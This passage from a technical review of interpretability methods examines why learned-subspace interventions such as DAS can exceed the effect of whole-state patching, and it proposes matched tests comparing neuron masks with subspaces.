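The rule also shows how large the excess can be. For a single direction d, the effect is (w·d)(d·Δ). If w and Δ form an angle θ of less than 90 degrees, the best direction lies halfway between them, and

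largest effect / whole-state effect = ½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

The ratio is 1 if the input moves the activation straight along the gradient, 1.5 if the angle between the movement and the gradient is 60 degrees, and about 3.4 if it is 80 degrees. The best direction has more effect than the whole change because it moves the activation further along w.

### The loss decides how large the effect is

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the source's answer becomes more probable, even after the learned part has more effect than the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared cross-entropy with a squared error that is smallest when the learned part's effect equals T, the effect of replacing the whole input. Both searches started from the same random directions.

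This comparison was run at the readout, which is the last block's output at the last token. Only the final normalisation and the output matrix come after it, so patching the whole state there has an effect of exactly T. The results cover 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters.

- **Cross-entropy** gave effects above T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. The median was between 1.64 T and 3.00 T, depending on the model.
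- **The squared error** gave effects a median of 3% away from T.

Only the loss differed, so these results are strong evidence that the loss causes most of the excess. The angle formula also accurately predicted the largest effect from an angle measured before training. On tasks with two possible answers, its median error was 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model, and the median angle was 79.7 degrees. These figures exclude Gemma-2, which limits the size of its final logits and fits the first-order theory less well.

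One alternative explanation is that the source input also changes something that works against the expected answer, which reduces the effect of whole-state patching. In CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, the pairs for number agreement can replace "minister" with "senators", changing the noun as well as its number. Tanyel and Ayvaz built new pairs that change only the number. The median excess per model was almost the same, with effects of 1.20 T to 2.14 T, compared with 1.17 T to 2.09 T for the original pairs.

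The excess also remains on new examples. On IOI templates not used in training, the learned effect exceeded T in all 13 models tested with two names. A held-out test excludes the effect of overfitting to particular examples, but a direction can still push every new example too far in the same way.

Cross-entropy does not always overshoot T. In IOI with twenty names, a single direction can't work for all the answer pairs, and even the best one had an effect below T in every model. At rank 16 and above, the learned effect was above T in every case.

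### Effects at sites that carry no signal

At most sites inside the network, whole-state patching produces only part of T, because the rest of the signal travels through other tokens. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the effect of whole-state patching at each layer and sentence region in six models of up to a billion parameters. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the input change reaches.

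At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output but whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when it included a second region of the same layer. The DAS effects were mostly small (median 0.04 T), but one in ten was above 0.43 T. A map of DAS scores would mark these sites as carrying the variable.

Much of the excess comes from attention. A head that gives a token little attention in the base run can start to attend to it if the exchange raises the token's attention score enough, and exchanging a learned direction can raise the score even if patching the whole state would not. To measure this, Tanyel and Ayvaz fixed all later attention patterns at their base-run values. This removed 58% of the total excess but only 10% of the total effect of whole-state patching.

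The size of the learned effect also depends on the loss's target. When a squared error was aimed at T, the learned effect still exceeded the effect of whole-state patching at most sites, because T is larger than what one site normally contributes. The learned effect ended up close to the site's own whole-state effect when the same loss used that as its target.

A direction can have more effect than the whole state even if it wasn't trained. Outside IOI, patching along the difference between the two classes' mean activations had 0.88 times the total effect of patching the whole state, and patching along the mean gradient had 0.93 times. Patching along the direction halfway between these two had 2.11 times the effect. Training with cross-entropy tends to find directions of this kind because they lower the loss.

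### CausalGym's ranking

CausalGym scores seven methods by how far their exchanges move the log odds, and also reports scores for whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz divided the published DAS scores by the whole-state patching scores. The median ratio was between 2.1 and 3.1 at each of the nine model sizes.

The benchmark's released code mistakenly swaps the token positions of the base and source inputs, which affects the comparison on 19 of the 29 tasks. On the other ten, DAS scored above whole-state patching in all 90 published entries, while the other methods did so in only 76 of 600. After Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected the code and reran the 19 tasks at five sizes, probes and differences of means came close to whole-state patching, and DAS still scored above it every time.

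CausalGym controls for a method's flexibility by subtracting its score on a version of the task with arbitrary labels. By this measure, DAS was more selective than whole-state patching on the median task only at the two smallest model sizes. DAS's high ranking therefore shows that it can find directions with large effects, but the ranking is poor evidence that these directions isolate the variable better.

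Some published scores above 100% don't reliably show that a part has more effect than the whole. Tigges and colleagues reported that a learned sentiment direction recovered 109.8% of the logit difference in a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code and got 114.7%, but with an uncertainty band from 85% to 137%, which includes 100%.

### Whole-state patching as a yardstick

Whole-state patching needs no training, so an objective can't inflate it. Tanyel and Ayvaz propose reporting it next to every learned effect in three steps:

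1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the site, either alone or as the effect the site adds when patched with one other region of the same layer, whichever is larger.
2. Divide the learned effect by it. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective chose, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If whole-state patching has no positive effect but the learned part does, don't conclude that the network uses the site.

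In every case, the check also repeats the learned exchange with attention frozen. It takes at most five forward passes per test pair and no gradients. The main example, run on Qwen2.5-0.5B, is the film review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it." The source version has negative words in place of the positive ones. Effects are given in multiples of T.

| Site | DAS | Whole state | Ratio | Removed by freezing attention |
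|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| second "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | – | 88% |
| readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |

The check would give different results for Makelov and colleagues' two IOI directions. The MLP direction lowers the logit gap by 46.7% although the whole MLP activation doesn't lower it at all, so step 3 applies. The residual direction, which they consider faithful, has 1.14 times the effect of the whole residual stream. Its effect is slightly inflated, but most of it is within what the network produces there.

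The check measures only the size of an effect, so a direction can pass it without being faithful. In the network with the state (x, 0, x), the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same effect as the whole state, even though the direction works through a dormant neuron. A ratio below 1 is not a failure, because a site may produce its full effect only together with another region.

The yardstick can also miss signals that need earlier tokens or three regions together, because Tanyel and Ayvaz exchanged only the last token of each region inside the network and combined at most two regions. They tested only rank 1 inside the network, and only base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, on three tasks. They measured interchange and don't extend the numbers to ablation or to steering, which adds a direction to the activations.

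Comparing a learned exchange with whole-state patching does not settle the argument about the word "illusion", as Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge, but it does separate two questions. Whole-state patching shows what a site contributes on these inputs, while a learned exchange shows what the network could be made to do through that site. Studies that try to locate the part a task depends on are concerned with what the site contributes, so for them an effect that only the learned exchange produces is misleading, whether or not it reveals something real about the network.

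### What this means for MIB's scores

Whole-state patching is a fair comparison only if the exchange should produce the source's own answer. In two-digit addition, exchanging the carry should change only the tens digit of the base's answer, so a subspace may score higher than the whole vector simply because it is more selective. The same is true of city facts, where other attributes have to stay unchanged.

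The answer letter is different because the correct output is the letter from the source prompt. In Gemma, DAS averaged much higher than the whole vector on this variable, and some of that difference could be excess at layers where the letter hasn't yet reached the exchanged site. This is only an inference, because nobody has reported the check for MIB.

Accuracy can't show whether an effect is inflated, because it measures only how many answers are right, not how far the logits move. Tanyel and Ayvaz found 317 cases at the readout in which DAS had an inflated effect but both DAS and whole-state patching got every test pair right. They also suggest that a method that scores above DAS, like the entries in the 2025 shared task, may have a larger excess rather than better localisation. The sum rule covers only orthogonal parts, so it doesn't apply to non-linear maps, but whole-state patching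 at the same site is still a valid reference for them.

### Neuron masks can exceed the whole too

Tanyel and Ayvaz didn't measure neuron masks, but their sum rule holds however a researcher chooses the orthogonal parts. For single neurons it becomes

w·Δ = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + w_dΔ_d

Suppose three neurons contribute 3, 1 and −2 to an output. Exchanging all three changes the output by 2, while exchanging only the first two changes it by 4. A loss that rewards larger effects will therefore favour a mask that selects only the first two. For the same reason, a mask may leave out interfering heads, like those identified using causal head gating.

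Masks can also activate dormant pathways, depending on the axes. In the opening example, exchanging either neuron alone does nothing, because the output doesn't depend on one and the other doesn't change. But if we rotate the example by 45 degrees, both neurons equal the feature and the output is h₁ − h₂, which is always 0. If the feature changes from −1 to +1, exchanging only neuron 1 changes the output by 2, exchanging only neuron 2 changes it by −2, and exchanging both changes nothing.

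Apart from a scale factor, this is the same network with different axes, so it is correct to describe it either as two opposing neurons or as a dormant direction. A mask can therefore activate a dormant pathway if the pathway is spread over several neurons.

A free subspace can select everything that a mask of equal rank can, so it can produce at least as much excess. Part of a subspace's advantage over a mask may therefore be excess.

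### Retention with a target

The search for a minimal viable subspace (MVS) should be less likely to find a part with more effect than the whole, because its KL loss penalises any departure from the intact model's output, including extra confidence in the right answer. Retaining the full space at every prompt token of a layer reproduces the intact model exactly, so the loss's target matches what the whole state at that site produces. This is not true of the squared-error loss, which targets T using a single region.

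Node masks differ in the same way. Haider et al. trained theirs to match the model's output, while Nam et al. and Gao et al. trained theirs to favour the right answer.

However, a matching output doesn't rule out a dormant pathway. The earlier state (x, 0, x), with the output 2h₂ + h₃ and a mean of zero, is an example. Retaining only the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives the state (x/2, x/2, 0) and the output x, as in the intact network. Ablating that direction instead gives (x/2, −x/2, x) and the output 0. The direction passes both tests that Kean and Boix-Adsera applied to their logic subspaces, although the network carries x to the output only through the third neuron.

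This shows that the tests can give misleading results, but it doesn't show that the logic subspaces are artefacts. Kean and Boix-Adsera worked in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely. Checking which heads and MLPs write to these subspaces, as Makelov and colleagues did for name order, would provide independent evidence.

Researchers can also restrict the search to directions in which the activations vary. In the three-neuron network, the activations vary only along (1, 0, 1), so exchanging that direction exchanges the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculate the effect of a looser restriction for an activation with 2,048 entries. If w and the mean change of the activations are 80 degrees apart, an unrestricted direction can reach 3.38 times the whole-state effect, but one confined to a subspace spanned by the mean change and seven random directions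 can reach only about 1.03 times. A mask over a few principal components imposes a similar restriction, so it may exceed the whole-state effect by less than DAS does, though nobody has measured this.

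## What a matched comparison has to hold equal

Two studies from 2026 separate reasoning from other abilities inside language models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues changed the activity of a few neurons chosen for one task. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on other tasks of the same kind but by only 2.5 points on tasks of other kinds. Kean and Boix-Adsera removed a subspace of one or two directions, which cut accuracy on syllogisms from 99% to 51% and hardly changed it on most other tasks.

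A drop of 48 points can't be ranked as stronger evidence than a drop of 26, because the studies differ in many ways besides the choice of neurons or directions.

### How the two designs differ

Han and colleagues used 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. In humans, each domain relies on a different brain network. Every task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different right answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =".

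They selected neurons by score rather than by training a mask. Each MLP neuron's score was the difference in its activation between the two prompts times the gradient, the same kind of estimated effect that MIB uses to rank nodes. For each task they selected the top 0.1% of neurons across all layers, which was 1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model.

To test a selection, they ran the model on a different task and gave the selected neurons the values they would have on the other prompt of the pair. Neurons selected for tasks in other domains served as a control of equal size. In all six models, replacing the values lowered accuracy more within the domain than outside it. The difference was large for formal reasoning, where accuracy fell by 32.0 points within the domain and 3.0 points outside it. For social reasoning, the drops were 7.9 and 2.0 points, and the difference was not statistically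 significant.

| | Han and colleagues | Kean and Boix-Adsera |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | 0.1% of MLP neurons, from all layers | one or two directions in one layer's residual stream |
| Chosen for | a large estimated effect when exchanged | preserving the output when all else is removed |
| Reference value | the value on the other prompt of the pair | the mean over neutral text |
| Intervention | exchange only | retention and ablation |
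| Tested on | other tasks in the same domain | the same task with new content and wording |
| Score expected from guessing | 25% | 50% |
| Model size | 24 to 123 billion parameters | 8 and 12 billion parameters |

The difference in test tasks already makes the drops hard to compare. Han and colleagues never tested neurons on the task they had selected them for, because an effect there would be trivial. The closest equivalent in the subspace study is PrOntoQA, the deduction task with invented categories, rather than the syllogisms that produced the 48-point drop.

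The scores also measure different things. Han and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the model prefers the right answer on both prompts. If an ablation makes the model give the same answer to both prompts of every pair, it gets exactly one prompt right per pair, so its ordinary accuracy is 50% but its score on pairs is zero. GPT-2 scored only 3% on the formal tasks because it usually preferred the same answer for both prompts. Damage that reduces ordinary accuracy to chance can therefore reduce the score on pairs to far below chance.

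### The reference value can change a drop fourfold

Setting activity to a mean removes information, while setting it to a counterfactual value supplies the opposite information. If the two directions in Qwen hold the verdict on an argument, replacing the activity along them with activity from an argument with the opposite verdict should push accuracy towards zero rather than 0.51. The same subspace would then produce a drop of nearly 100 points.

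Han and colleagues measured the effect of this choice for their neurons in Qwen2.5-32B. The table shows the percentage-point drop in accuracy within the domain, with the drop on other domains' tasks in parentheses.

| Domain | Counterfactual value | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 (0.4) | 6.2 (0.6) | 8.5 (0.7) |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 (2.7) | 8.0 (0.6) | 6.2 (0.7) |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 (3.6) | 1.8 (0.6) | 3.7 (0.6) |
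| Social reasoning | 5.6 (1.5) | 1.9 (0.6) | 1.5 (0.6) |

Every reference value gives a larger drop within the domain than outside it, so the main conclusion holds. But the size of the drop depends on the reference value. Formal reasoning loses 32.9 points with counterfactual values but 8.0 with means. The ranking of the domains also changes, with the language neurons mattering most when the reference value is zero and the formal-reasoning neurons mattering most otherwise.

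Han and colleagues expected counterfactual values to do the most damage because they actively mislead the model. The selection method probably contributes too, because it ranks neurons by the estimated effect of replacing them with these same values. Only the counterfactual column therefore tests the neurons with the replacement used to select them.

The 8.0 figure uses the same kind of reference value as the logic subspace, so it is a closer comparison than 32.9. But it still comes from a different model, different tasks and a different score.

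In other cases the reference value determines whether there is any effect at all. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that setting neurons selected for English to zero did no detectable damage on English text, but setting them to their mean on other languages had the full effect. On English text these neurons average within about half a standard deviation of zero, so zero is an ordinary value for them. Their mean on other languages is about 1.5 standard deviations away. For every other combination of model and language in the study, the neurons' average was 1.7 to 2.0 standard deviations from zero, so zeroing them was a large change.

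### Accuracy and KL divergence can disagree

*Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several ways of choosing about a tenth of a model's components. On new four-option questions, the intact model had an accuracy of 0.64, and the masked models scored between 0.13 and 0.21, below the 0.25 expected from guessing. The best method beat edge attribution patching by 0.02, with an uncertainty interval that includes zero. The methods were indistinguishable by accuracy, but the families of methods differed clearly in KL divergence on the same questions.

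KL divergence is the more sensitive measure here, but all the masks failed at the task, so the one with the lowest KL divergence is only the closest of several poor imitations of the model. The comparison needs both task performance, to show whether the selection works, and KL divergence, to show how closely it follows the model.

The choice of metric doesn't always matter. Sun and colleagues ranked components of Llama-3.1-8B by KL divergence and by similarity to an internal signal for following an instruction. On the task they checked, the two rankings yielded nearly the same attention heads and MLP neurons.

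Accuracy also depends on how a study counts ties when a model runs in a 16-bit number format. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that the logits of two answers are often exactly equal in this format, and it doesn't count these ties as changed answers. A study that counted them would report more changed answers from the same runs.

### Different parts, same behaviour

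Researchers usually compare two selections by the parts each one contains. Bayat Makou and colleagues show that this can be misleading, using a task in which the model only has to copy a word. The prompt has five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model has to produce the target. They varied how common the words were, with four frequency bands and a mixed control, and searched for circuits three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

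The Jaccard index measures the overlap of two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. By this measure, circuits for the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits for different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032. The gap was statistically reliable in every model and could mean that models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

In the next test, however, Bayat Makou and colleagues started from the connections common to all conditions and added those found for only one band. The added connections improved copying on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on that band. The apparently specialised connections were therefore almost equally useful across bands.

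The original band still had a small advantage, but this also depended on the reference value. The advantage was significant with values from a corrupted prompt but not with means. It nearly disappeared with zeros, but zeros also reduced the larger models' accuracy to near chance, where any difference would be hard to detect.

The same study measured how much a score depends on which connections the evaluation keeps. A strict evaluation keeps only the selected connections. A looser one keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection, and this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

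A node mask follows the looser rule, because keeping a head keeps all of its outgoing edges. A node mask and an edge circuit that name the same components can therefore get very different scores. Their sizes have to reflect what each evaluation keeps, which MIB's weighted edge count is meant to do.

### Repeating the search on resampled data

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much a circuit depends on the sample of prompts. They resampled the original dataset 100 times, with replacement, and repeated the whole search on each new dataset. Pairs of the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.561 across three models and three tasks, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. The average was higher for circuits found on freshly generated prompts (0.790) and on paraphrased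 prompts (0.799).

Part of this instability comes from the model. When the effect of each connection in GPT-2 small was measured exactly, one prompt at a time, the standard deviation over prompts was typically about half the mean. The gradient-based estimate that most searches use was noisier, and its standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Settings can matter as much as data. On the Greater-Than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of the same method found circuits of 28 and 10 connections, with only three in common (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Yet the circuits disagreed with the intact model on almost the same share of prompts, 19% and 20%. A reader can't tell from such scores which circuit describes the model, and a researcher who runs the method only once won't find the second circuit.

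Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if the mean Jaccard index over at least 100 resamples is above 0.8. They tested only gradient-based searches for connections. Learning a mask also involves averaging over a finite dataset and applying a threshold, so learned masks could be unstable too. Causal head gating found quite different heads across its ten seeds.

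The Jaccard index can't be used for subspaces, which have no list of parts to compare. A measure that works for both kinds of selection is

overlap = trace(P₁P₂) / k

where P₁ and P₂ are the projection matrices of two selections of size k, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For two neuron masks, this is the share of neurons they have in common. For two subspaces, it is the average squared cosine of the angles between them, so it equals 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random selections of size 2 from 4,096 dimensions have an expected overlap of 2/4,096, or 0.0005, in both cases. Using this measure, researchers could compare the stability of masks and subspaces directly.

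### Removing enough, but not too much

Jiang shows that the amount removed can reverse a conclusion about necessity. He trained small networks of five architectures, each with 128 channels, on tasks that require tracking a state. Two of the tasks were reporting whether the number of ones so far in a string of bits is odd or even, and combining a sequence of permutations. On these two tasks, removing the single direction that a linear probe uses to read the state reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%, so the networks appeared to hardly need it.

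Jiang then fitted a probe, removed its direction, fitted a new probe to what remained, and continued until no probe did better than chance or 100 directions were gone. In nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, removing all these directions reduced the accuracy above chance by 78% to 98%. Removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 4%. The state was necessary, but the networks stored it in many directions.

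Removing more directions creates a different problem. On a third task, tracking how deeply brackets are nested, the search reached its limit of 100 of the 128 available directions in every network. The table shows the share of above-chance accuracy that a transformer lost.

| Directions removed | Chosen by probes | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.59 |

When 100 directions are removed, most of the damage comes from losing so much of the vector, whichever directions they are, but with only 32 removed, nearly all of it depends on the particular choice. A random control at one size therefore doesn't justify a conclusion at another, and a comparison of two methods should use a size where random selections are still harmless.

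A selected group of neurons needs a comparable control group. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a strict control that shuffles neurons between the selected groups within each layer. Each shuffled group has the same size and layers as a real one, and all its neurons come from groups that explained at least one prompt. This control is harder to beat than a random draw from the entire model, where many neurons may be inactive.

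### No unit of size is neutral

To compare a mask with a subspace at equal size, we need a way to measure size. The obvious candidates are the number of parts, the number of free parameters and the length of a full description, but these measures give different results for the two studies.

| Measure | Logic subspace in Qwen3-8B | Task neurons in Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Parts selected | 2 directions | 1,769 neurons |
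| Share of those available | 0.05% of 4,096 | 0.1% of 1,769,472 |
| Choices to make | 8,188 real numbers | 1,769,472 yes-or-no choices |
| Bits to write it down | about 131,000 | about 20,000 |

The subspace is much smaller by the number of parts, and the set of neurons is much smaller by the number of bits. (The last row stores each real number in 16 bits. For the neurons, it takes the logarithm of the number of ways to choose 1,769 out of 1,769,472.)

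**Free parameters.** A basis for a rank-k subspace of d dimensions has dk entries. Many bases span the same subspace, because mixing the k basis vectors with each other changes nothing, and this removes k² degrees of freedom. What remains is

dk − k² = k(d − k)

A subspace of rank k in d dimensions has k(d − k) free parameters. For k = 2 and d = 4,096, this is 2 × 4,094 = 8,188. A subspace of rank 4,094 has the same number, because choosing 4,094 directions to keep is the same as choosing two to remove. The formula measures how much freedom the search has, so it can't be used to measure how much of the vector the subspace keeps.

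Every mask at a site is also a subspace, so when the two have equal rank, the best subspace must do at least as well as the best mask on the training objective. If it does better, the reason may be how the network stores the variable, or only that the subspace search could adjust 8,188 continuous quantities, while the mask search chose two positions.

Matching description length in bits favours masks just as strongly. Any mask over 4,096 channels takes at most 4,096 bits, one per channel. The smallest subspace, a single direction, has 4,095 free parameters and takes 65,520 bits at 16 bits each. At that precision every subspace takes more bits than any mask, so the two couldn't be compared at equal size. Coarser rounding would narrow the gap. Researchers could round a learned basis more and more coarsely until the KL divergence starts to rise, which would show how much precision the subspace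 needs.

The number of nodes depends on how the architecture is divided. An attention head counts as one node but may hold 128 entries. Even single neurons are not a fixed unit, because replacing one with two identical copies, each with half the original's output weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. A mask that kept the original neuron now has to keep both copies, while a subspace still needs only one direction because the copies always have the same activation.

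Each unit of size favours one method or changes with the architecture, so no conversion rate between neurons and directions can make the comparison fair. It is safer to plot performance against size, using rank as the size axis at a single site and reporting the other measures alongside it. The comparison also needs a separate control for how flexible each method's search is.

### A design for a matched test

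No published study appears to have tested MVS against a learned node mask on the same task. The test proposed below uses the syllogisms and Qwen model from Kean and Boix-Adsera because their work already provides the subspace half of the experiment.

| Held equal | Setting for both searches |
|---|---|
| Site and tokens | the residual stream after layer 22, at every prompt token |
| Operation | h → μ + P(h − μ), where μ is the mean over neutral text |
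| Objective | KL divergence from the intact model at the end of the prompt |
| Prompts | the same training set; new content, new templates and nonwords for testing |
| Control tasks | the same set, with the answers labelled 1 and 2 in one version and A and B in another |
| Sizes | 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 |
| Compute | the same number of training steps, including tuning and failed runs |
| Tests | retention, then ablation of the same selection without retraining |

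The only difference is the form of P, which is diagonal for the mask and UUᵀ for the subspace.

The result shouldn't depend on one way of training masks. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) uses two as baselines: a sigmoid mask that gradually sharpens during training and a mask of hard-concrete gates. A researcher could train both and use the one that performs better on a separate validation set. For a mask of exactly k channels, the researcher would keep the k channels with the highest gate values and set the others to their mean values.

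One run of the subspace search should start from the best mask's channels, to guard against a failed search. The steps used to find that mask then count towards the subspace's compute. Another run should start from random directions, to show whether the search can find a good subspace without the mask.

**Compute.** Ten sizes and three seeds require 30 fits per method. At 1,600 steps per fit, as in the original MVS search, the two methods together take 96,000 steps before tuning. This is only a third more than the steps that search needed for each additional rank across its 15 depths.

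#### The choice of site

Residual-stream channels are a poor basis for a mask, so it would be unsurprising if a subspace outperformed a mask over them, and that result would be weak evidence about masks over MLP neurons.

The same test would not work on the neurons of a single MLP, because the residual stream bypasses the MLP and the model might still judge syllogisms correctly with none of those neurons kept. The mask would have to cover the MLPs of all layers at once, and the subspace method would need a projection of matching rank in each one. The subspace method would also have more opportunity to use directions that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, as Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2. Each site favours one method, so a fair study needs to test both sites.

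#### Random selections and flexible searches

At each size, 100 random masks and 100 random subspaces would show how much damage an arbitrary selection of that size does. In Qwen, this control can mislead because a single channel holds 99.98% of the variance in many layers. A random mask of two channels almost never includes that channel, but a random direction nearly always has a small component along it, about 1/64. Ablating that direction therefore spreads part of the large channel's deviation over all the other channels. Given these variances, each of them shifts by about as much as it normally varies.

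Random subspaces could therefore look more destructive than random masks for reasons unrelated to the task. Drawing both from the remaining 4,095 dimensions would avoid this. Jiang took a similar precaution by also testing random directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the probe's direction.

Training both methods on an arbitrary rule can control for the flexibility of the search, which random selections can't do because they aren't trained. The rule should be one the model wouldn't normally follow, such as answering 1 when the argument is about furniture and 2 otherwise, whether or not the argument is valid. If a subspace of rank 2 can make the model follow this rule on new prompts and a mask of two channels can't, the subspace's advantage on real syllogisms may come partly from its power to steer the model.

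*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes a further control for small networks that researchers can train several times. They remove from one network the subspace found in a separately trained copy, as well as random subspaces of the same rank. Removing the other copy's subspace should do little damage unless separate training runs store the answer along the same directions. The same check would work for neurons.

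#### What to report

For each method, the study would plot KL divergence and recovery against size, on training prompts and on each set of new prompts. Reducing a curve to a single area can hide failures. *Matryoshka attribution* explains that the logit difference in MIB's circuit score has no upper limit, so a very large value at one size can cancel out poor values at others.

A matched comparison needs separate curves for retention and ablation. The study of neuron communities counts a group of neurons as explaining a prompt only if ablating the group causes a KL divergence of at least 0.7 and retaining it keeps the divergence at or below 0.2. A new validity probe should follow each ablation.

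Repeating the smaller fits on resampled training prompts, and measuring the overlap between selections, would show whether either method finds the same parts each time. Repeating the evaluation with counterfactual values instead of the mean would show how much the result depends on using the mean. The counterfactual results should include the effect of exchanging the whole state next to each learned effect, as Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend.

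The curves could separate explanations that the published figures leave open. Suppose the subspace reaches a recovery of 0.95 at rank 2 and the mask needs 200 channels to match it. If the gap is just as wide on new prompts, and neither method can impose the arbitrary rule, the network stores the verdict along directions that each combine many channels. If the gap appears only on the training prompts, the subspace has overfitted. If the mask over MLP neurons does nearly as well as the subspaces in the MLPs, the gap in the residual stream is due more to its channels than to masks in general.
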